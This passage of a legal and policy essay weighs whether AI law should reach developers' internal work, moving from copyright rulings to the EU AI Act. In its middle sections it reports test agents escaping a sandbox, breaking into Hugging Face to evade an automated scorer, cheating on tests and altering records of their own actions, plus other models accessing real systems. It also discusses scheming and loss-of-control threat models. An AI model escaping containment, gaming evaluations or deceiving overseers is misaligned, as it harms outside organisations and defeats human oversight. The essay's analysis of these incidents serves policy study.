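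There are good reasons to read the decision narrowly. Ross's system was not generative. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were also less creative than novels and that Ross competed with their owner more directly than most AI developers do. Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, nevertheless expects the reasoning to apply to generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong even about headnotes, because it misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea when there are few ways to state that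 idea.

Ross lost because of an internal act, but the court judged that act by the product Ross meant to sell. A law firm that trained the same software only for its own lawyers would be a harder case. It wouldn't take customers from Westlaw, though it might cancel its own subscription.

### Can the weights themselves be a copy?

A developer may delete its training data and keep the model. Whether it still has a copy of the data depends on how much the model has memorised.

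A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. If a song lyric appears on thousands of web pages, the software makes that adjustment thousands of times, until the correct next token is almost certain at every step. Someone who supplies the first line can then get the rest from the model, even though no file in the weights contains the lyric.

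The probabilities can also be used to measure memorisation. The chance that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it will do so about 60% of the time. A model that reproduces a 50-token passage half the time must therefore give nearly every token a very high probability, which is hard to explain by general knowledge of English.

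A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied this kind of measure to downloadable models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They found that the largest models had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. In *Kadrey*, by contrast, testing had produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Both results can be right, since very popular books are quoted and copied far more often online. A model's weights could therefore contain a copy of one author's book but not of another's.

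The Copyright Office thinks a model's weights may infringe a work's copyright if they retain a substantial amount of its protected expression. A court would have to establish this separately for each work.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on November 11, 2025, a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. The court compared these answers with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

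German law protects against copying in any form, and the court held that this includes text fixed in a model as numerical probabilities. Nobody could read the lyrics directly from the numbers, but the court found it sufficient that people could recover them with technical help. (The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result for piano rolls in 1908.) The court also held that the EU exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and retaining a whole lyric in a model goes beyond analysis. The court found that the answers to users also infringed, and held OpenAI responsible for them rather than the people who typed the requests. The ruling was open to appeal.

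A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion on different facts. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its most obvious claim was that Stability had copied millions of photographs in training. Getty dropped that claim near the end of the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and British copyright law does not cover copying done abroad. It also dropped its copyright claim over particular outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

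Getty was left to argue that the model was an "infringing copy", which Stability had brought into the UK by making it available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. Training on a work changes the weights without necessarily leaving a copy in them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because early versions of the model had generated images with its watermark. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

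These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that particular lyrics could be recovered from the model, whereas the evidence in London was that the model held none of the photographs. Munich and *Bartz* conflict more sharply, because Alsup assumed that Anthropic's model contained compressed books and still found fair use. The Munich court held that the stored copy was itself an infringement, while Alsup's finding depended on whether the copy reached a reader.

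The Munich approach could apply to a model that never leaves its developer, since the developer would infringe by holding the weights. But GEMA proved its case by asking a public chatbot for lyrics, and Cooper and colleagues could measure probabilities because Meta had published Llama's weights. An outsider can't run either test on a model that only staff can use.

### The EU case that could not reach training

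*Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian court referred to the EU's highest court, is that court's first generative AI case. A Hungarian news publisher claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. An Advocate General, a member of the court who advises the judges before they decide, gave an opinion on November 3, 2026. The opinion does not bind the court, which had not ruled a month later.

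Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advises the court not to answer the questions about training. Szpunar considers them hypothetical for two reasons. First, nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, the special right that EU law gives press publishers covers only online uses of their publications, and in Szpunar's view training is not an online use. Better evidence about the training data would have resolved only the first problem.

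Szpunar discusses the hypothetical questions anyway, warning that some of his views are provisional. He concludes that training involves reproducing protected works, and he considers the stages before training separately from the finished model. In his view, applying the text and data mining exception to training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works nor unreasonably harms their owners. This favours developers who have lawful access to the works and respect opt-outs. He also asks whether EU law can protect against training done outside the Union, the kind of difficulty that defeated Getty's training claim.

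The questions about Gemini's answers avoided both problems. When someone asks about the news, a chatbot may retrieve current articles and base its reply on them. Szpunar counts this as an online use, and users can see the result. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes when Szpunar thinks this may infringe, which is when an answer lets people skip the article or when the article is collected from behind a paywall. Facts remain free to use. The paywall point resembles *Bartz* because it concerns how the company gets the text as well as what the user reads.

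### How the evidence came out

Lawsuits gave outsiders much of what they know about how AI companies collect books. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Outsiders already knew of one pirate collection, Books3, because developers had shared it openly. Discovery revealed Anthropic's much larger downloads and its internal plans for a library of books. In the Meta case, the court unsealed messages in which employees expressed unease about downloading pirated books on company computers.

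Courts can give lawyers access to more than documents. In lawsuits against OpenAI, authors' lawyers inspected training data in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection. In a related dispute, judges ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that newspapers could look for copied articles. Most of what the lawyers see stays confidential, and the public learns only what a judge quotes or unseals.

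Evidence from one case can also lead to another. Music publishers were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics when Alsup's ruling described the company's downloads from pirate libraries. They tried to add a piracy claim to that case, but in October 2025 the judge hearing it refused, finding that they should have investigated sooner. In January 2026 they filed a new lawsuit covering more than 20,000 songs.

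Plaintiffs get discovery only if they can already make a plausible claim, which copyright owners are unusually well placed to do. They know exactly which works are theirs, and they can sometimes get a model to repeat them. In Ross's case, the contractor's memos could be compared with Westlaw's headnotes line by line. Downloaded files and contractors' work also leave records that survive for years. And because US law sets a sum for each registered work, the authors who sued Anthropic could threaten it with enormous damages without showing that any of them had lost a sale.

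Copyright had this effect because copying triggers it, and a company can copy works before it has a product or even a working model. That trigger also limits what the law can do. A developer that buys every book and deletes what it does not need has met Alsup's objections, whatever its model can do. Szpunar similarly writes at the start of the opinion that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications.

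## Does the case for judging only outputs hold for AI safety?

Sag presents non-expressive use as a principle of copyright and nothing wider. But the reasoning can be restated for technology law in general:

1. The harm a law guards against occurs only when something reaches people outside the company.
2. Computation inside the company sends nothing out.
3. The law should therefore attach to a technology's outputs or its release, and leave internal work alone.

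Jeremy Howard's 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* defends a similar conclusion. Howard wants governments to regulate applications of AI, because the law then deals with "real harms" and can hold the people most responsible for them directly liable. This approach also spares legislatures from having to guess which experiments are dangerous, and researchers from needing permission to run them.

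### What copyright protects and what safety law protects

If Sag is right about what copyright law protects, the claim about harm is true almost by definition in copyright. Sag (2023) could therefore tell the US Senate Judiciary Committee that training a generative model on copyrighted works is "usually fair use" without knowing what the model would be able to do.

Safety law protects people's lives, property and security. A company can harm outsiders only through some chain of events that reaches them, so the claim remains true in a weak sense. But the chain need not include a reader, a customer or a decision to release anything, because a program can damage a stranger's computer without communicating anything to anyone.

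Timing also matters more for safety than for copyright. Anthropic could compensate authors years after it downloaded their books, but money can't make up for a death in the same way. Safety law therefore has more reason to act before anyone is hurt. That means regulating the company when it creates the risk, which may be well before release.

### The Hugging Face incident

The claim that internal computation sends nothing out became harder to believe in July 2026. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls one of them Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released by late August. OpenAI tested how well large numbers of agents running on these two models could exploit software flaws. The test took place in a sandbox,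 an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and July 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Internal Model 1 carried out most of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also entered four accounts on four other companies' services. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

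Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and harming it was not a goal in itself. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 700 agents took part. The agents had already worked out how to get the test's answers by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face's servers mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could stop it from detecting the cheating. OpenAI later pointed out that its version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, which means the attack could not have improved their score.

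Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had detected and contained the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. The company traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

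OpenAI had earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known about either event at the time.

One could reasonably call this a failure of containment and say that the law should simply punish the break-in. But the conclusion that law should attach to "outputs or release" is ambiguous about whether it could. A law against harmful effects on outsiders can cover the attack whatever the model's status, but a law that applies only once a model is released cannot, because OpenAI never planned to release Internal Model 1 and has since deactivated it.

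The comparison with stored books also fails here, because the scans in *HathiTrust* could have got out only if someone stole them, while OpenAI's agents could get out on their own.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of data from a working database. The earliest incidents were in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the three models involved was a research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release.

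These cases were less dramatic than OpenAI's. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept going. The incidents give less support than OpenAI's to relying on victims to raise the alarm, however, because the two organisations Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

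OpenAI and Anthropic had safeguards that would probably have helped, but had switched them off for the tests. OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and software used in its public chatbot, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also found that its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system covered most internal coding agents and not these evaluations. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases.

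The problem may extend beyond cybersecurity tests. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A law that applies only at release gives a company a legal reason to protect its customers from a model, but no equivalent reason to protect everyone else from the version its staff are testing.

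### Theft, insiders and faster research

Outsiders can also get a model by stealing its weights. They can then run it without the developer's filters, and further training can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer can't recall the stolen copy. A check at release might find that the public version is well protected, but by then the weights may have been on the company's servers, at risk of theft, for months.

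Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it decided in April that Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In response, it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Besides theft of the weights, it now plans for its own models breaking out of its systems and for outsiders using AI to break in.

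Employees who already have access to an unrestricted internal model could also use it to commit fraud or plan an attack. Criminal law would usually cover the resulting crime, but it does little to make the company limit who can use the model or keep records of what they ask it. Stix and colleagues recommend rules that give staff different levels of access according to what they need, possibly with security clearances for the most capable systems.

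Stix and colleagues, however, concentrate on two larger threats than ordinary misuse. In one, a company uses AI to automate its own research and pulls far ahead of its competitors. It may then release less, because selling access to its best models would help others catch up. The people who control the company could gain great economic and political power before a government noticed, which Stix and colleagues fear could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

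The argument for judging outputs is hard to apply to this scenario because there might be no dangerous product and no break-in, only a long series of lawful business decisions. The scenario is a prediction that depends on AI research speeding up much more than anyone has yet shown. But if it happened, a law triggered only by harmful outputs might never apply.

The other threat is loss of control. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and hide the fact. If a company unknowingly uses such a system for AI research, the system gets access to code and computing power because its job requires them. It can then influence how the company trains the next model, or even do the safety research meant to catch it. Any harm to outsiders might come much later, through a different model that had passed its checks at release.

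The July incident is partial evidence for this. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The company had therefore strengthened a dangerous habit without noticing. The agents also altered records of their own actions to deceive the scorer, but as far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a better test result. This looks more like covering up cheating than waiting for a chance to pursue some larger aim, so the incident does not prove the full scenario.

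In *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post from November 2026, Brinton argues that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Using METR's data on Anthropic, Brinton estimates that between late February and late September the company's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. The proposed rule would close this gap and let the public see the models that were speeding up AI research.

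The rule is appealingly simple, but it assumes that the same models are dangerous in internal and public use. A company might withhold a model from the public because strangers could use it to design a weapon, even though a small group of vetted researchers could use it safely. A model harmless in a public chatbot could do damage if allowed to edit training code. The rule might also push a company to release a model too early so that its own staff could keep using it.

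### The case for leaving internal work alone

Release still matters most for many dangers. A public model may have hundreds of millions of users, some of whom want to do harm, whereas a company has far fewer staff, knows who they are, and can fire them. A duty to check a model before release also makes the company study it while still internal, so the law influences internal work without regulating it directly. The damage in July was also limited. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's repeat of the test suggests that the safeguards it prepares for the public work fairly well.

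The case for judging only outputs mostly holds for dangers such as a chatbot helping a stranger make a weapon. It holds less well for a model that is never released and so never reaches the check. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies fear some models are too powerful ever to release. If they are right, a rule that applies only at release would cover the safer models but miss the most dangerous ones, which the company could keep using. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for safeguards that cover risky uses inside companies as well as public releases.

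Research freedom is a better reason for caution. Safety researchers need to see what a model can do at its worst, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI removed safeguards before testing their models' hacking skills. A law that required the public version's safeguards at every stage would make these tests much less informative, and companies would release models they understood less well. Researchers also can't specify in advance everything they expect an experiment to show, so a permit system could discourage unusual but useful work.

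However, a law could require containment and monitoring while leaving researchers to choose the questions they test. Anthropic writes that evaluating a model without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Such a law would not remove the conflict entirely, because some tests need internet access to be realistic. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

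Internal controls cost money and delay research, as the companies' own responses show. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company described "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In April, before it knew of the incidents, it had frozen all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb such delays, but a university laboratory or a start-up might not be able to, and its models may be nowhere near capable of breaking into another company's systems.

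This is a good argument against imposing the same duties on everyone, but it is less persuasive against duties that depend on what a model can do. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Stix and colleagues also limit their proposals to highly advanced systems, partly to avoid holding back other work. A common rule might even reduce one disadvantage for the companies it still covers. A developer that pauses alone loses time to its competitors, but a common rule would at least make those in the same jurisdiction pause too.

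Regulating what developers do internally can also put trade secrets at risk. A company's training methods may be worth more than any single product, and a regulator that collects this information can leak it or become a target for spies. Stix and colleagues suggest giving safety information to selected government agencies and cleared staff instead of publishing it. There is some evidence that confidential access can work. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their reasoning, and the two organisations published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI chose the investigators and asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and June. Protecting secrets is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide what they see.

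### Would existing law be enough?

People who accept that internal work can hurt outsiders may still think new rules are unnecessary. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) argues that some concerns about AI are best left to existing policies or to gradual adaptation by society and markets. In the United States, breaking into a computer is already a crime, and people injured by carelessness can already sue. These laws apply whether or not an AI company has released anything.

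The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers and allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that the statute requires proof of intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, treat a company's liability for an autonomous agent's break-in as an open question.

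An appeals court has answered part of this question in a different setting. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user who gave the agent its task had accessed Amazon's computers, rather than Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court also urged caution about extending an anti-hacking statute to new technologies.

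The ruling protects a developer whose customer directs the agent, but it might not help one that is testing its own model. In the July incident, OpenAI had both built the agents and given them their task, so there was no separate user to hold responsible. But a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. British law may have a similar gap. The UK's computer-crime statute dates from 1990, long before autonomous agents could cause real cyber harm. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to release such a system negligently or recklessly.

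Negligence fits the facts better. A victim would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. The victim would not always need to understand the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares an AI system to a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from what happened without examining the car's data.

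Lior's example works because everyone can see the car. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had broken in until OpenAI told it, and two of the organisations that Claude models entered did not know they had anything to sue about. So even if negligence law covers internal testing, a company may have little to fear from it. Even a successful claim comes after the harm, and damages large enough to deter a company work only if the company can pay them and someone survives to collect them.

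On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit directly targets internal conduct, and neither law requires that a model be released. If the state wins, it will be much harder to argue that current law can't reach a company's testing.

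The complaint also gives reasons to doubt that such lawsuits are enough. It alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California says its subpoenas produced mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

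No court has decided the case yet. California is asking for an order against the practices, repayment of people's losses, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, though a court could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more, but the state could ask for one only after Hugging Face had noticed an intruder and OpenAI had recognised it as its own.

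## When the EU AI Act covers a model that is never sold

California had to rely on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance for its case against OpenAI. The European Union has a statute written for AI, the AI Act, which places special duties on developers of the most capable models and can apply even when nothing is sold. But its drafters, who worked from EU product-safety law, did not state whether it covers a model that only its developer uses, and lawyers disagree on this.

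### What the Act's terms mean

*Article 2* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, lists who must comply, starting with "providers", the organisations that develop AI, or have it developed, and supply it under their own name. The Act covers a provider, wherever it is headquartered, if it places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the market in the Union, or puts an AI system into service there.

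Placing a system or model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Under the definitions that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a company does this when it supplies the product for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include offering it as a free download.

Only a system can be put into service. A provider does this by supplying the system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer (a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority) or "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds a tool to assess loan applicants and gives it to its own staff has put the tool into service, although it has sold nothing.

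The Act has no "own use" rule for models, which matters because systems and models carry different duties. The rules for systems ban some practices, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and otherwise apply mostly to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. An agent that helps engineers write code probably falls under none of these rules. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable kind, must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyberattacks among those dangers. The Act could therefore cover an internal coding agent as a system but require almost nothing of its developer, unless the model inside it also counts as placed on the market.

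### Four routes into the Act

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four ways to read Article 2 as covering internal deployment.

The strongest argument for coverage relies on "own use". The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't require users outside the company, and its definition of putting into service expressly includes a provider's own use. Giving staff in Paris access to an internal agent easily fits that wording. Pistillo adds that when a provider intends a system for internal work, that work is arguably its intended purpose. Some doubt remains about what "in the Union" requires, for example when an employee in Paris uses an agent that runs entirely on servers in Texas.

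Another route is Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers established or located in the Union, wherever the system comes from. A developer that uses its own system is also a deployer, so the provision readily applies to a European company or an American company's Irish subsidiary. Pistillo suggests that individual European employees of a foreign developer could also count as deployers, but this is less convincing because people who use a tool at work normally do so under their employer's authority. The route also adds little in practice, since most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems and the labelling of AI content.

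Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union when their system's output is used inside it. Pistillo imagines a foreign developer that runs a research agent at home and sends the results to its European staff. The wording covers this case and closes an obvious loophole, but it is very broad. Read literally, it would cover an agent in San Francisco because an employee in Dublin acted on one paragraph of a memo the agent had drafted, so a court might well look for a way to limit it.

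The weakest argument for coverage treats internal deployment of a system as placing it on the market. Pistillo points out that the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A 2023 EU regulation also defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a developer places an agent on the market by giving it to its own engineers. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The drafters also wrote "on the Union market" in the first definition and "in the Union" in the second, which suggests they meant different things.

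The three better routes concern systems only. To bring in the model as well, Pistillo relies on a recital.

### Recital 97

Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* gives the full text of the most relevant one here. It confirms that the duties for general-purpose models begin once a provider places the model on the market. The three sentences after that are hard to reconcile.

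Under the first, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo's argument depends on this rule. Staff almost always use a model as part of a system, and giving that system to staff in the Union puts it into service, so the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Models and internal systems can be closely connected. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on the company's Gemini models, and Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of Gemini.

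Pistillo also argues that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models but exempt those built on more capable general ones. This is a fair point but not decisive, because the drafters may have accepted some unevenness. Pistillo acknowledges that the Act generally imposes lighter duties on general-purpose models than on systems.

The next sentence counts against Pistillo's argument for covering models. It says the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meeting notes would normally be excluded, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because it affects their rights even if only the personnel department uses it. The words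 "in any case" suggest that this exclusion takes priority over the rule about models built into systems. Pistillo quotes the exclusion only in a footnote, which makes the argument look stronger than it is.

But the next sentence again supports Pistillo. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" of the Act because of their potential for serious harm. This looks like an exception to the exclusion, since it comes straight after it. On that reading, purely internal use could exempt ordinary models but not the most capable ones, so the Act would cover the models that leading developers keep for themselves.

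This is probably the best argument for covering them, but it is open to challenge. "Relevant obligations" could mean only those that apply once a provider has placed the model on the market, and Article 2 covers general-purpose models only on that condition. A court that refused to let a recital extend an article could disregard both sentences that favour Pistillo. It could then reach the opposite result without relying on the sentence about internal processes, because internal use would not count as placing the model on the market.

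### Three exemptions for research

The Act also has three exemptions for research and development, which the July 2026 amendments left in place. They overlap, but they cover different things and stop applying at different points.

| Provision | What it leaves out of the Act | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and used only for scientific research, and their output | Any other purpose |
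| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a system or model | Placing it on the market, putting it into service, or testing it in real-world conditions |
| Article 3(63) | Models in research, development or prototyping, which do not count as general-purpose models | Placing the model on the market |

An agent that designs training methods shows the difference between Articles 2(6) and 2(8). While engineers are building the agent, Article 2(8) exempts their work from the Act. Once the agent starts designing methods for the company's next commercial model, Pistillo would say the company has put it into service. Only Article 2(6) could then exempt the agent, and only if designing those methods is "scientific" research.

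Pistillo thinks a model that is never sold usually doesn't qualify for the Act's scientific research exemption. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and keeps other systems used for research and development under the Act. Pistillo interprets this distinction using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar one. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

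By analogy, scientific AI research would include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so they can study the behaviour in a controlled setting. It would also include training models to study how their internal computations work. Work that improves a company's training methods or uses its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

The analogy works for the easy cases, but Pistillo raises several problems with it. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific but far exceeds laboratory scale. In EU data protection law, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can also change, since a company might adopt a learning method that its researchers had tested out of curiosity.

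The word "sole" makes the exemption much narrower for leading developers, because a general agent that both studies a model's internal workings and fixes product code has two purposes. However, the article covers systems "or" models, so a developer might build a dedicated research system around a general model and claim the exemption for that system.

Article 3(63) excludes models still in research from its definition of a general-purpose AI model, so the duties for general-purpose models can't apply to them. Recital 97 repeats this exclusion but, unlike the article, limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A developer that uses a model for both experiments and ordinary office work could therefore claim the exclusion under the article but not under the recital.

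The exclusion also lasts until the provider places the model on the market, which might never happen if the company doesn't intend to sell it. Pistillo's argument about models built into internal systems is therefore especially important, because without it a company could keep a model in research indefinitely and owe none of the model duties.

### The Commission's guidelines and law firms' advice

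In July 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation of the Act in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through a programming interface, a download or a public chatbot. They also include using a model inside the company, if that use is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights in the Union.

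The Commission has therefore turned the exclusion in Recital 97 into a positive rule, under which an internal use that fails either condition can count as placing the model on the market. Pistillo cites this example to support the broadest reading of "placing on the market", but quotes only "used for internal processes" and omits the conditions that follow. With those conditions included, the guidelines support a narrower claim.

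Law firms presume the opposite. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally. In its first example, a financial technology company's staff use a model to help produce investment recommendations. Clients never see the model, but it is essential to the service and affects them, so the company is its provider under the Act. In the second, a company's employees use a model to draft internal reports and summarise work, and that company is outside the Act.

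Both sides accept that internal use can sometimes bring a company under the Act. On models, Weil starts closer to the guidelines than Pistillo does. But Weil's advice concerns models and doesn't settle whether the Act applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use. Pistillo's argument is stronger on that question. Weil's advice also doesn't address the sentence in Recital 97 about systemic risk. The omission is understandable, because most of a law firm's clients will never train a model that poses such risk, but the sentence could change the answer for the few companies that do.

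Much then depends on the word "essential", which neither the recital nor the guidelines' example explains. One could argue that an agent that wrote some of a chatbot's code is merely convenient, because the company can run the chatbot without it. This argument is weaker when agents complete a large share of a company's engineering work, as OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. At some point the company could not offer the same service without them, but the Act provides no way to determine when.

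### Models that do reach the market

When a developer does sell a model in the Union, the Act can also cover part of the time the model spent inside the company before the sale. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. Freshfields reports that, in the Commission's view, this duty applies throughout the model's lifecycle, starting with the first large pre-training run. The guidelines treat it as one model throughout its development, sale and use, so an early version that only staff can use and the later version that customers pay for would normally be the same model in law, even if the early version has far fewer safeguards.

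The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the relevant one here, and Meta has not signed.

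Pistillo quotes several of the Code's commitments that concern internal work. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. They may proceed with developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code also counts the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider a model's capacity to do that research as well as how customers could use it.

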